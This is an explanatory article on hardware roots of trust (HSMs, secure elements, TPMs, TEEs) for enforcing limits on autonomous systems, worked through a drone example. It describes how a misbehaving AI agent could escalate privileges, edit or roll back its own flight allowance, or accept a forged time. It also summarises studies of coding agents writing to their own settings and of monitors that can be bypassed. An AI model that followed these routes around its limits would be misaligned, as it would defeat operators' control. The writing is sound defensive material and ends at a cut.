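# Hardware roots of trust for autonomous systems: key custody, secure elements and trusted time

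## The devices, the state they protect and the attackers considered

A hardware root of trust is a component that the rest of a computer system depends on for a few security functions, such as holding a secret key or checking which software starts. *Roots of Trust* (2016), a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines roots of trust in general as "highly reliable hardware, firmware, and software components" that perform such functions. Firmware is software that a manufacturer builds into a device. No deeper component checks a root of trust, so it has to be secure by design. According to NIST, engineers build many roots of trust in hardware so that malware on the machine cannot tamper with their functions.

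Banks have relied on such components since the 1970s and mobile phone networks since 1991. A newer use is in autonomous systems, which are robots and software agents that act without a person approving each step. Such a system has limits on what it may do, how often and until when, and on who may stop it. If the system's own software can write to the file that holds these limits, that software, or an intruder who has compromised it, can change them. A separate protected component can hold the limits instead, but this puts them out of the software's reach only if six conditions hold. One is that the action cannot go ahead without the component's output.

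### The running example: a drone with forty flights

Suppose an electricity utility flies an inspection drone along its power lines. An AI agent on the drone's main computer, the host, plans the route and decides when to take off. The drone also carries a payload, a small sensor that it can release onto a cable.

Each morning the utility's control centre sends the drone a grant, a signed statement that gives a system defined and limited authority. The grant allows 40 flights within 24 hours. It runs under a lease, which is authority that expires after a short time unless renewed. The control centre renews the lease every 10 minutes, so a full day has 144 lease periods. Releasing the payload also requires a safety officer's approval.

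The grant stays the same all day. What changes is the authority state, the stored facts that fix what the drone may do now. If the grant took effect at 08:00 and the drone has flown 17 times by 11:24, its authority state looks like this:

| Field | Value at 11:24 | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Inspection: fly and photograph, no payload release | A new grant; for a single release, the safety officer's approval |
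| Remaining allowance | 23 flights | Each take-off lowers it by one |
| Expiry of the grant | 08:00 tomorrow | Only a new grant |
| Expiry of the lease | 11:30 | Each renewal moves it 10 minutes on |
| Revocation epoch | 7 | The operator raises it to cancel grants |
| Policy in force | Hash of the flight policy, version 12 | A signed policy update |

The revocation epoch is a number that only increases, and any grant with a lower number is void. If the utility loses confidence in everything it signed this week, it raises the drone's epoch to 8, which immediately voids every grant with epoch 7.

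Software with write access to this table could replace the 23 with 40. It could also save a copy of the whole table at 08:01 and restore it at noon. This second attack is a rollback, which replaces the current stored state with an older, genuine copy. A rollback is harder to spot than an edit because every byte of the old copy was once correct.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, 256 bits (32 bytes) for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The drone can therefore store 32 bytes instead of the whole flight policy. When someone presents a document as version 12 of the policy, the drone hashes it and compares the result with the stored digest.

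Anyone can compute a hash, since it involves no secret. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *K*, which the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*) to the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. The SIM card in a mobile phone follows this pattern. *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices* (Gunn, Asokan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the card holds a secret key and the network operator keeps a copy. When the phone connects, the network sends a random number, the card computes a response from that number and the key, and the network compares the response with its own result. The random number is a nonce, a value used only once, so the network can tell that the response answers its current request. Without it, an eavesdropper could record one valid response and replay it for years.

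Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with a private key *sk*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the matching public key *pk*. The drone needs only the utility's public key to check a grant, so a thief who takes the drone apart finds no key that can sign new grants.

A tag or signature does not show when it was made, so yesterday's grant still verifies today. To prove freshness, the signed message must include a nonce, a counter value or an expiry time.

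### Four kinds of security device

A security device is any separate protected component that holds keys or state for the host. Four kinds matter for autonomous systems.

A **hardware security module (HSM)** is a tamper-resistant computer, usually in a data centre, that generates, stores and uses keys on request. A caller sends a message and gets back a signature, while the private key stays inside the HSM. Gunn and colleagues recount that the first civilian HSMs served IBM mainframes in the 1970s and helped to secure early cash machines. Today an HSM is either a stand-alone box or a card that plugs into a server, usually with a coating that shows signs of tampering. Some models delete their keys when they detect an attempt to open the device.

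In the common arrangement that Gunn and colleagues describe, the HSM generates a working key, encrypts it under its own master key and gives the encrypted copy to the host to store. Any HSM with the same master key can then use that working key. This makes backup convenient, but whoever controls the master key also controls every working key encrypted under it. Most HSMs offer a fixed set of cryptographic commands. A few can run a customer's own code inside the protected enclosure, which is useful for enforcing authority limits such as "no more than 40". The term "HSM" is also used somewhat broadly. Motorola developed an embeddable HSM for military radios in the late 1990s, and carmakers use the term for a security coprocessor inside a vehicle's control unit.

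A **secure element** does a similar job in one small chip. GlobalPlatform, the industry association that standardises these chips, defines it in *Introduction to Secure Elements* (2018) as a tamper-resistant platform that hosts applications and their keys under rules set by identified authorities. SIM cards, bank cards and chips soldered into phones all qualify. In GlobalPlatform's digital car key example, the secure element in a phone holds the key, an authenticated app directs the chip to use it, and the owner can temporarily share the key with the secure element in a valet's phone.

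A secure element differs from an HSM mainly in that it travels with the equipment, so an attacker may physically hold it. It also has far less processing power and memory. GlobalPlatform's *The Trusted Execution Environment* (2015) reported that typical secure elements ran at between a few and 20 MHz, with a few tens of kilobytes of working memory. Those figures are eleven years old, but the gap between a card chip and a phone processor remains wide. A secure element can run small custom programs, but only with the consent of the party that controls the chip, which on a SIM card is the network operator.

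A warning in the same paper applies directly to a drone. The protection covers only the chip. An attacker can often simply remove a secure element from the device, and the link between the two is only as strong as its weakest point, typically on the device's side.

**Trusted Platform Module (TPM).** A TPM is a standardised component that holds keys, counters and a clock, and records which software a machine has started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, which reached version 185 in March 2026. ISO/IEC published an older edition as an international standard in 2015. Weinhold's *Trusted Computing*, a lecture course at TU Dresden, stresses that TPMs are passive devices. A TPM answers the commands it receives and cannot halt the processor beside it.

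A secure element accepts new applications, whereas a TPM has a fixed command set. Those commands let the owner of a TPM 2.0 attach conditions to a key, for example that a counter is below some value or that a second party has signed, and combine conditions with "and" and "or". Weinhold gives hundreds of milliseconds for an operation on a slow TPM. At 200 milliseconds, a TPM completes five operations a second, which is ample for a drone that takes off every twelve minutes but would seriously slow a software agent that makes dozens of calls a second.

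The term "TPM" refers to a set of functions, not a level of physical protection. A laptop's TPM may be a separate tamper-resistant chip on the motherboard, part of the chipset, or firmware running on the main processor. Only the separate chip has its own physical protection.

**Trusted execution environment (TEE).** A TEE is an isolated part of the main processor that runs trusted programs. It shares silicon with everything else, but the hardware blocks the operating system from the trusted programs' memory. Gunn and colleagues report that Nokia's engineers first planned a separate security chip for their phones around the turn of the century. The company judged it too expensive, so they built a logically isolated mode into the main processor instead. The processor designer ARM introduced a similar design, TrustZone, in about 2003, and it now accounts for the vast majority of TEEs in mobile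 devices.

A TEE therefore runs at nearly the speed of the host, has far more memory than a secure element and can hold large programs, usually after the manufacturer has authorised them. It usually lacks the physical protection of an HSM or a secure element. GlobalPlatform calls TEE security sufficient for most applications in a paper written to promote TEEs, but according to the comparison table in the same paper, resistance to hardware attack depends on the implementation and the host processor.

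Gunn and colleagues use "TEE" for anything that offers isolation, secure storage and attestation, including HSMs and TPMs. They note that others reserve the term for the isolated mode of a main processor. The narrower sense is more useful when physical attack is a concern, because the broad sense covers both a steel-cased module and a processor mode.

| Device | Location | Physical protection | Programmability | Speed |
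|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Data centre, as a box or server card | Strong; some models erase keys on tampering | Mostly fixed commands; a few models run customer code | High, with dedicated cryptographic hardware |
| Secure element | One chip in a card, phone, vehicle or drone | Strong for the chip, none for the device around it | Small applications, with the controlling party's consent | Low; slow link to the host |
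| TPM | Separate chip, part of the chipset, or firmware | Strong only for the separate chip | Fixed commands, with conditions on keys | Up to hundreds of milliseconds an operation |
| TEE | Inside the main processor | Varies, usually weak | Substantial programs, after authorisation | Close to that of the host |

By convention, different kinds of computer use different devices. TPMs are standard in business laptops and in every Windows 11 PC. Secure elements and TEEs are in most mobile devices, according to Trusted Computing Group's *As the worlds of mobile and computer collide* (2019). Robots and drones use devices from both groups. For vehicles, SAE's *Hardware Protected Security Environment* (2025) compares GlobalPlatform's secure element and TEE specifications with SAE's own recommended practice, J3101. GlobalPlatform had no certification profile specific to J3101 at that point, so a GlobalPlatform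 certificate does not by itself show that a part follows J3101.

### Secure boot and attestation

A protected key is of limited use if nobody knows what software is requesting signatures. Secure boot addresses this by checking software when the machine starts. Unmodifiable code in read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust, with the read-only code as its root.

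Weinhold contrasts secure boot with authenticated boot, the approach that TPMs support. Authenticated boot lets any software start and keeps a record of it. The TPM contains a few registers (usually 24) that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. To extend a register, the TPM computes

*R*<sub>new</sub> = SHA-256(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *x*)

where *x* is the hash of the next component and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The first code to run hashes the firmware into the register and passes control to it. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a single altered byte anywhere in the sequence produces a different number.

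In attestation, a device sends that number to someone else in a signed report of what hardware and software it is running. The utility's control centre sends the drone a nonce, and the TPM in the drone's host signs the nonce together with the register values, using a key that a certificate ties to a genuine TPM. The control centre checks the signature and compares the values with those of the software it approved. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. A match shows which program started, but not what an AI agent inside that program has since decided to do or whether an intruder broke in after the start.

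### Counters give order, clocks give duration

The drone's grant contains a limit in flights and a limit in hours, and each needs its own instrument.

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only increase. In Weinhold's description, the TPM version has two operations, read and increment. The counter establishes the order of records, so a record marked 17 is older than one marked 18, whatever the host reports. Monotonic counters are also the standard remedy for rollback. The software stores the current counter value inside the protected data and increments the counter whenever it writes a new version, so any older copy carries the wrong number. The counter does not measure elapsed time, and a drone's counter can read 17 whether its flights took three hours or three months.

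A trusted clock measures elapsed or calendar time, and the host cannot set it back, stop it or slow it beyond a known bound. It can show that the 24 hours are over or that ten minutes have passed since the last renewal, but not how many times the drone flew in that period.

### Five levels of attacker

Security engineers describe attackers by their capabilities. Gunn and colleagues distinguish a software adversary, who may control one application or the whole operating system, from a hardware adversary, who can handle and manipulate the components. The hardware adversary can be the person who possesses the device, as in their example of a phone user trying to break the lock that ties a subsidised handset to one network. For autonomous systems, it helps to split the software adversary further and to add the people who run the security devices, which gives five levels.

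1. The system's own software, or an intruder in it, without administrator rights. On the drone, this is the planning agent's process.
2. Full control of the host, including its operating system, files and drivers.
3. Control of the host and also of its network and time sources. This attacker can drop or delay radio messages and feed the drone a false satellite time signal.
4. Physical access. The attacker can open the drone, probe its chips, swap parts or cut the power at a chosen moment.
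5. An insider or supplier who holds administration or update keys, such as an HSM administrator at the utility or the firm that signs the secure element's firmware.

Levels 2 and 3 each include the level before. Levels 4 and 5 are separate from this progression, since an insider with an update key, for example, may never come near the drone.

A misbehaving AI agent starts at level 1, because it runs as ordinary software under whatever account the utility gave it. It may reach level 2 by finding a flaw in the operating system or an administrator's password in a configuration file. From there it may reach level 3, if the host can reroute traffic or choose its own time server. Level 4 requires physical access, through a robot or a cooperative person, and level 5 requires keys that people hold. An agent that edits the flight allowance to finish its inspection round counts as an attacker even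 if it isn't hostile, because a thief would do the same thing. The levels describe what an attacker controls. Whether a given device withstands that much control is a separate question, and the record of broken devices provides evidence on it.

### Where each part sits on the drone

The utility's HSM sits in its control centre and holds the private key that signs grants and lease renewals. A secure element on the drone, mounted on its own small circuit board, holds the authority state, the flight counter and the utility's public key. A battery-backed timer inside the secure element's protected package is used to determine expiry. The host can read this timer but cannot set it. Many secure elements on the market have no such timer, but this example assumes one. The control centre keeps calendar time. The gate is the component that performs or blocks the action after checking the security device's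 output. In this example, it is the motor controller, which shares a MAC key with the secure element.

A morning then runs as follows.

1. Just before 08:00 the secure element produces a nonce, and the host passes it on by radio. The control centre checks an attestation of the host's software. Its HSM then signs a grant that contains the nonce, the limits and revocation epoch 7.
2. The secure element verifies the signature, the nonce and the epoch. It sets the allowance to 40 and notes the timer reading at which the 24 hours will end.
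3. The planning agent asks to take off, and the motor controller supplies a nonce of its own. The secure element checks the lease, the expiry and the allowance, lowers the allowance to 39, and returns a tag over the motor controller's nonce. The motor controller checks the tag and starts the rotors.
4. Every ten minutes the secure element issues another nonce, and the HSM signs a renewal that contains it. If no renewal arrives, the timer passes the end of the lease and the secure element produces no more take-off tags.
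5. To release the sensor, the agent also needs the safety officer's signature on that particular release, made with a key on the officer's own smart card. The secure element verifies it before producing a tag for the release mechanism, which has a gate of the same kind.

The host carries all of these messages but holds none of the keys. It is harder to decide what should happen when a drone's lease runs out in mid-air, because a motor controller that cut the power would drop the aircraft onto the line below.

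## What must hold for hardware to keep a limit out of software's reach

On the inspection drone, the host relays every message about a take-off but cannot write the number of flights left. The argument for this design has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Software with enough privilege can alter any state that it can write.
2. An autonomous system, or an intruder in it, may gain that privilege.
3. A limit that has to bind such a system must therefore sit behind a boundary that the privilege does not cross.

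The premise about writable state is nearly a truism, yet designers often try to get around it by signing or encrypting the file that holds the limit. This works against an intruder who can reach only the file, but an attacker with full control of the host can also change the program that checks the signature. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) likewise wrote that a single hostile user of a shared computer could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls.

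The premise about gaining privilege is only that it can happen. AI agents acted outside their intended scope in a series of incidents in 2026, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, but those incidents do not show that hardware would have prevented them. The company Manifold Security collected 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, and fewer than a quarter included a full account of the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. For most of the cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a stored limit played any part.

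The conclusion does not specify what forms the boundary. It could be a chip, but a separate process, a hypervisor or someone else's server might do as well.

### Anderson's three criteria

Anderson's study also supplied the standard test for such a boundary. The Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified material on one computer, whose users had different clearances and could write and run their own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements.

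- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the checker, the checker's verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be verifiable, or in Anderson's words "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

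Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the machine failed the requirement that the check always run. Counting the operating system as part of the checker would not have met the requirements either, because nobody could completely test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

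Hardware had a place in this scheme, though mostly inside the processor that ran everything else. Anderson favoured machines that checked each memory reference in hardware, but recommended only exploring the idea of spreading operating-system functions over physically separate machines. An earlier Defense Science Board task force report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, edited by Willis Ware, had already concluded that software safeguards alone were not sufficient, though neither the task force nor Anderson's group was writing about security chips.

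### From three criteria to six conditions

Anderson listed the reference monitor's assumptions as reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and working hardware. An air force could post guards around a computer room, but a security device on a drone over a power line has no guards, and a host that may be hostile carries all its messages. Someone therefore has to establish for the device what Anderson could assume. Together with the three criteria, those assumptions give six conditions.

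1. **The key cannot leave the device, and the device uses it only under checked rules.** Anyone with a copy of the secure element's MAC key could produce take-off tags without the secure element, so a copied key defeats a tamperproof monitor. The part about rules follows from the requirement that the check always run. A device that signs whatever the host sends keeps its key safe and enforces nothing. The rules must also be simple enough to verify, as "allowance above zero and lease still valid" is.

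2. **Old state cannot return.** The permissions in Anderson's scheme changed when an administrator changed them. The drone's allowance changes with every take-off, which makes a rollback worthwhile. Tamperproofing therefore has to cover the age of the state as well as its content.

3. **Nobody outside the device can slow or reset its time.** A ten-minute lease never ends if the timer stands still. Here the tamperproof requirement extends to something the device measures.

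4. **The wrong party cannot change the rules.** The utility needs a legitimate way to install a new grant or policy, and an attacker may try to use it. Anderson's assumption about identifying users becomes a requirement that the device can distinguish the utility's instructions from the host's.

5. **The action cannot happen without the device.** This is the "always invoked" criterion applied to motors, payments or network requests. If the rotors can start without a tag, the secure element's refusal has no effect.

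6. **The device withstands the attacker in question.** Anderson assumed physical protection and working hardware. A chip that holds up against full control of the host may still give up its key to someone with a laboratory, so this condition means little until the owner names an attacker level.

Some limits need fewer than six conditions. For example, a lifetime cap of 40 flights with no expiry needs no clock. But an expiring, revocable grant such as the drone's needs all six, and a sound counter does not make up for a missing gate. Even when all six hold, the agent can waste its 40 flights or fly them badly.

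Designers of controls for AI agents often assume that an action cannot happen without the check, but this is hard to establish. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats mediation as complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) assumes that the deployment has a protected verifier, exclusive control of the capability and no alternative paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design that checks agents' tool calls inside an operating-system kernel, first claimed that the check covered all 123 paths. After a new count on a running machine, its author withdrew the claim and reported 59 paths, of which 43 went through a check.

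### How coding agents fare against the criteria

If an agent's own software met Anderson's criteria, its operator could keep the limits in that software. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how close current agents come by treating each one as an operating system. ("Ring 0" is a processor's most privileged mode.) They took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in the documentation, source code and research literature on agents built around language models. Eleven carried over with essentially the same meaning, and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's compliance or on a check that did not cover every path. The remaining 14 had changed so much that the usual security reasoning no longer applied.

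Many of the gaps are in the places where an authority state would have to be kept. All six mechanisms for resource accounting, such as quotas, were missing, so the researchers found nothing in these agents like the drone's count of 40. The agents also lack their own privilege level. By default, the model's output runs with the full authority of the user who started the program, and the agent writes its own action log. An agent at attacker level 1 therefore needs no extra privilege to change a limit stored in the user's own files.

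Thirteen experiments then tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action whatever the model chose to do. The results matched the desk analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict for two, from missing to present but weakly protected. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, but Li and colleagues did not test whether they would then adopt the changed settings.

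Using the textbook list, Li and colleagues also found that agents lack a trusted clock, a gap that existing lists of attacks on agents had not covered. An agent receives the current date as text. In 30 runs, the researchers placed a false date in a note while the agent worked on renewing a certificate or observing a freeze on software changes. The note altered no decision, because the agents looked up the machine's own clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs with the true time, they used the correct date. The researchers recommend a clock that only moves forward and that the agent cannot change, with the time checks outside the model. Looking up the machine's clock gives limited protection, because that clock belongs to the host and an attacker at level 2 can set it.

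The study's totals are less certain than they appear. Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' reading of documents and designs. Each mechanism counts once, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing quota. All runs with a real model used the same model, without the interactive interface, and most combinations had only five runs. Five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The products also change quickly.

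Li and colleagues then graded common defences by Anderson's three criteria. Rules in an agent's prompt failed all three, because the model reads them in the same input as the untrusted text they are meant to control. A sandbox that the host enforces around the agent passed all three.

### The case for a software boundary

The sandbox passes the researchers' test of tamperproofing, which is that the agent cannot modify the defence that governs it. A boundary in ordinary software meets that test if the attacker never gets beyond level 1, which counts against the view that the argument leads straight to hardware.

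*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits an agent into two processes. One runs the language model and has no access to files or a command shell, and it can connect only to the model's provider and the other process. The other, called the engine, can act but does no planning. A validator in the engine checks each proposed action against fixed rules. Depending on the action, a pattern matcher and a trained classifier may also check it, then a second language model, and finally a person. An error at any stage blocks the action. At start-up, the agent process tries several operations that the sandbox should prevent, and the system does not run if any succeeds.

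To test the design, Fokou assumed that the language model was already hostile and fed 280 harmful actions directly to the validator. The default settings stopped 277 of them and blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings stopped all 280 but also blocked 18 of the 50. These figures probably overstate the system's performance. Fokou designed it, wrote the tests and fixed gaps in the rules that early runs had exposed, so the final score does not measure how well the validator handles new attacks.

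For the drone, the choice of threats matters more than the score. Fokou leaves rate limits and quotas to other mechanisms. A 41st flight is no more harmful in itself than the 40th, so a validator that judges each action separately would let it through. The engine could easily close that gap by keeping a count. An attacker who controls the operating system is a harder problem, and Fokou places that attacker outside the threat model. Fokou concedes that if someone compromises the engine, "the entire security model fails". Fokou compares the validator to a TPM, which is fair with respect to the agent's process but not to an administrator of the machine, who can replace the engine. *Kairos* (2026), another monitor that runs on the agent's host, is also assumed to be tamperproof.

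A hypervisor is a control program that runs whole operating systems inside virtual machines. Anderson named this as one of two ways to build a secure shared computer. If the agent's host is a virtual machine, an attacker who takes it over completely still cannot write to the hypervisor's memory unless the hypervisor has a flaw. A small hypervisor might also be verifiable, since Li and colleagues cite seL4 as a real operating-system kernel that is. But whoever operates the hypervisor can restore an old copy of everything running on it, because hypervisors routinely save and restore virtual machines.

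**A remote server** is the most persuasive alternative when it also performs the action. Suppose an agent pays bills from a bank account and the bank enforces a spending cap of £500 a day. The bank's computers keep the running total and move the money, so the bank will refuse a payment that exceeds the cap even if an attacker fully controls the agent's machine. A secure element in the customer's computer could protect the credential that identifies the customer, but it would not strengthen the cap.

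Two recent proposals for AI agents also enforce limits from outside the model. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a separate mechanism issues a temporary authorisation valid for one exact action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a broker between agents and cloud infrastructure, and every route for changing that infrastructure accepts only the broker's credentials. Neither design needs a security chip on the agent's machine to enforce its limits.

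The table below compares these options with a TEE and an HSM. "Holds" means the attacker cannot raise the limit or make it last longer. The entries assume that the component works as designed and applies the limit itself, and that the action cannot happen without the component.

| Where the limit sits | 1: the agent's own software | 2: full control of the host | 3: host, network and time sources | 4: physical access | 5: insider or supplier |
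|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process on the host | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hypervisor beneath the host | Holds | Holds | Count holds; expiry needs a time source that the attacker cannot falsify | Usually fails | Fails against its administrator |
| Remote server that performs the action | Holds | Holds | Holds; the attacker can cut the connection, which stops the action | Holds if the attacker has only the agent's machine | Fails against the server's administrator |
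| TEE | Holds | Holds if a protected counter prevents rollback | Expiry also needs a clock that the host cannot set | Varies, usually weak | Can hold against the host's administrator; fails against whoever can authorise its software |
| HSM | Holds | Holds | Holds if it has its own clock | Strong | Can hold against one administrator if changes need several; fails against a supplier who can replace its firmware |

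The last row depends heavily on the HSM applying the limit itself. Most HSMs offer only fixed commands. If a program on an ordinary server keeps the count and requests a signature from the HSM, the HSM protects only the key, and an attacker who controls the server also controls the count.

### When hardware adds most

A defender of hardware can accept most of this and still argue that security devices are worth having when the system works offline or when its owner does not trust the administrators. The drone is a test case for both claims.

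Suppose the utility removes the flight counter from the drone, and the control centre approves each take-off by radio instead. The count is then kept on a server that the drone's host cannot write to. This takes 40 short exchanges a day, and the drone cannot take off where the radio fails. The drone still needs some protected hardware. Its motor controller has to check each approval with a public key that the host cannot replace, because the rotors are on the drone and a server cannot physically stop them. A connection can replace the protected counter and timer, but not the gate. At the bank, a remote limit works well because the gate and the count are in the same building.

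Without a connection, the value of local hardware depends on how long the drone may act alone. With a ten-minute lease and a flight every 12 minutes, a host that could rewrite its own counter would gain about one flight before the protected timer stopped it. For the drone to work a full day in a valley without radio coverage, the utility has to issue a 24-hour lease. That is long enough for 120 flights at the same pace, and only the protected counter prevents the 80 that exceed the limit. The claim about offline work is therefore sound, but shorter leases reduce the benefit of the hardware, and a utility with good radio coverage may reasonably choose them instead of a more elaborate chip.

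Hardware can reduce the number of people able to raise the limit, but not to zero. On an ordinary server, the administrator can edit the count or restore an older one from backup. An HSM that applies the counting rule itself can prevent this, but only if the administrator does not also hold the keys that change the rule. If the distrusted administrator runs the HSM alone, the utility has paid for the device without solving the problem. The utility must also trust the HSM's supplier, since a firmware update can change the rule.

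The reply also omits physical possession. A drone that lands in the wrong place may be taken by someone with tools and time, even if its radio link works and its administrators are honest. That person can reach the motor controller but not the control centre's server. A tamper-resistant chip can still protect the keys and the counter on board. Theft is much less of a risk for a software agent that only makes payments through a bank, because its cap stays at the bank and a thief who takes its computer gets at most a credential that the bank can cancel.

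## Keeping a signing key inside a device and controlling its use

Anyone who can obtain signatures from the HSM in the utility's control centre can give the drone any authority a grant can express. Commercial HSMs are good at keeping such a signing key inside the device, but in their usual configuration they hardly check what they sign.

### The life of a key in an HSM

Most HSMs accept commands through PKCS #11, a programming interface that the standards body OASIS maintains. When an HSM receives a command to generate a key pair, it draws random bits from a noise source inside its enclosure, computes both keys, and returns the public key and a handle, which is a reference number for the private key. Generating the key inside the device matters because an imported key has already existed elsewhere, and the HSM cannot erase copies made there.

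The same command fixes the key's attributes. For the grant-signing key, the important ones are these:

| Attribute | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CKA_SENSITIVE | True | The HSM never outputs the key unencrypted |
| CKA_EXTRACTABLE | False | The HSM does not export the key in encrypted form either |
| CKA_SIGN | True | The key can sign |
| CKA_DECRYPT, CKA_DERIVE | False | The key cannot decrypt data or produce other keys |
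| CKA_LOCAL | True, recorded by the HSM | The HSM generated the key itself |
| CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE | True, recorded by the HSM | The key has been unexportable since its creation |

A caller can make a key sensitive or unextractable later but cannot reverse either change. The ban on encrypted export stops a caller from using the interface to obtain the key in plaintext. Suppose a caller is allowed to use another key, *K*, both to encrypt keys for export and to decrypt ordinary data. The caller could export the signing key encrypted under *K*, then submit the result as ordinary data and receive the decrypted signing key. If CKA_EXTRACTABLE is false, the HSM rejects the export request.

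To get a grant signed, a server in the control centre logs in to the HSM with a password or certificate and sends the grant's hash. The HSM checks that this account may use the key and returns a signature. A separate administrator account creates and deletes keys. The HSM receives only the 32-byte hash, so it cannot check whether the grant allows 40 flights or 4,000.

A hardware fault could destroy the only copy of the key, so the utility needs a backup. Because the key's attributes forbid ordinary export, manufacturers provide a separate backup function that relies on the master key the owner's HSMs share. With this arrangement, "the key never leaves the device" means that it never leaves this group of devices. Owners usually require a quorum of several people to enrol another HSM in the group.

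An HSM can also keep an audit record of the commands it carries out. A common design chains the entries together with hashes, the way a TPM extends its boot registers, so editing or deleting an old entry changes every later value. The HSM periodically signs the latest value. Cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, so an auditor also needs a recent signed value stored somewhere else. *Azure Cloud HSM Hardware Audit Logging* (Chawro, 2026) presents hardware logging for one of Microsoft's cloud HSM services as additional evidence of what administrators did. After a break-in, the utility would also want a list of every signature made with the key. The HSM can supply a complete list only if the key never left the device, because it can't log signatures that a thief makes elsewhere with a copy.

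At the end of the key's life, the HSM overwrites it, but any enrolled HSM can still restore it from the encrypted backups until someone deletes them or destroys the master key. To complete the retirement, the utility also has to make the drones stop trusting the matching public key. Until then, they will keep accepting the key's old signatures.

### A copied key: Storm-0558

In 2023, Storm-0558, a group associated with China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The group didn't need passwords because it had a copy of one of Microsoft's signing keys.

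When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, a Microsoft service issues a token, which is a signed statement that the user has logged in. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. With the private key, the intruders could create tokens for any user. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts, so it should not have worked on a government department's mail, but Microsoft's token validation also had a flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account", according to its report as quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

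Microsoft did not know how the intruders had obtained the key. According to The Stack's *Microsoft roasted by CSRD over security key theft*, Microsoft had kept the key in poorly protected "legacy" infrastructure and had not replaced it for seven years, and the intruders took 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department raised the alarm after noticing suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Detection by a victim rather than by Microsoft fits a copied key, since a forger who signs on his own computer leaves no entry in the owner's signing records.

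Nobody can prove that an HSM would have prevented the theft without knowing its route, but a key that an HSM generates and never exports does not appear in a configuration file, a memory dump or an ordinary server backup, which rules out most of the likely routes. Replacing the key regularly would also have helped, provided that the mail servers stopped accepting the old one. An HSM would not have fixed the validation flaw, so an intruder who could send requests to an HSM holding the consumer key would still have received tokens that opened government mailboxes.

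Microsoft has since moved the keys. In a September 2024 progress report on its Secure Future Initiative, it said that its consumer and business login systems, in both the public and US government clouds, now generated, stored and automatically replaced their token-signing keys in Azure Managed HSM, a central service that other machines reach over the network. In April 2025 it added that the consumer signing service now ran in confidential virtual machines, which use a TEE to keep the cloud's own administrators out, and that the business service would follow. This protects the software that sends requests to the HSM, which matters once the key itself is hard to steal.

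### While the intruder can still send requests

Suppose an intruder controls the utility's signing server from 09:00 until noon, when the security team notices and changes the server's credentials. If the signing key is stored in a file, the intruder can copy it during those three hours and keep signing with the copy after the credentials change. The danger lasts until every drone in the fleet has stopped trusting the matching public key.

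With the key in an HSM, the intruder can make no new signatures after noon. But three hours is a long time. At 1,000 signatures a second, which is a moderate rate for an HSM, the intruder could collect 10.8 million of them. Each is genuine, and each remains dangerous for as long as the drones accept it. The exposure therefore ends at

*t*<sub>eviction</sub> + *v*<sub>max</sub>

where *v*<sub>max</sub> is the longest remaining validity among the messages signed. If the HSM signs any hash it receives, the intruder chooses that validity. A login token typically carries only its own start and end dates, so an intruder with three hours of access could prepare tokens for every week of the coming year.

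The intruder cannot stockpile grants for the drone in advance, because each must contain a nonce from the drone's secure element. The intruder can still sign grants for the nonces that arrive that morning. A grant signed at 11:59 would last until 11:59 the next day, unless the utility raised the revocation epoch on the drone first. Non-export and the message format together therefore limit the damage to about a day. They would not limit the number of flights the drone made during that time if the forged grant permitted them.

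### Signing without reading: Bybit

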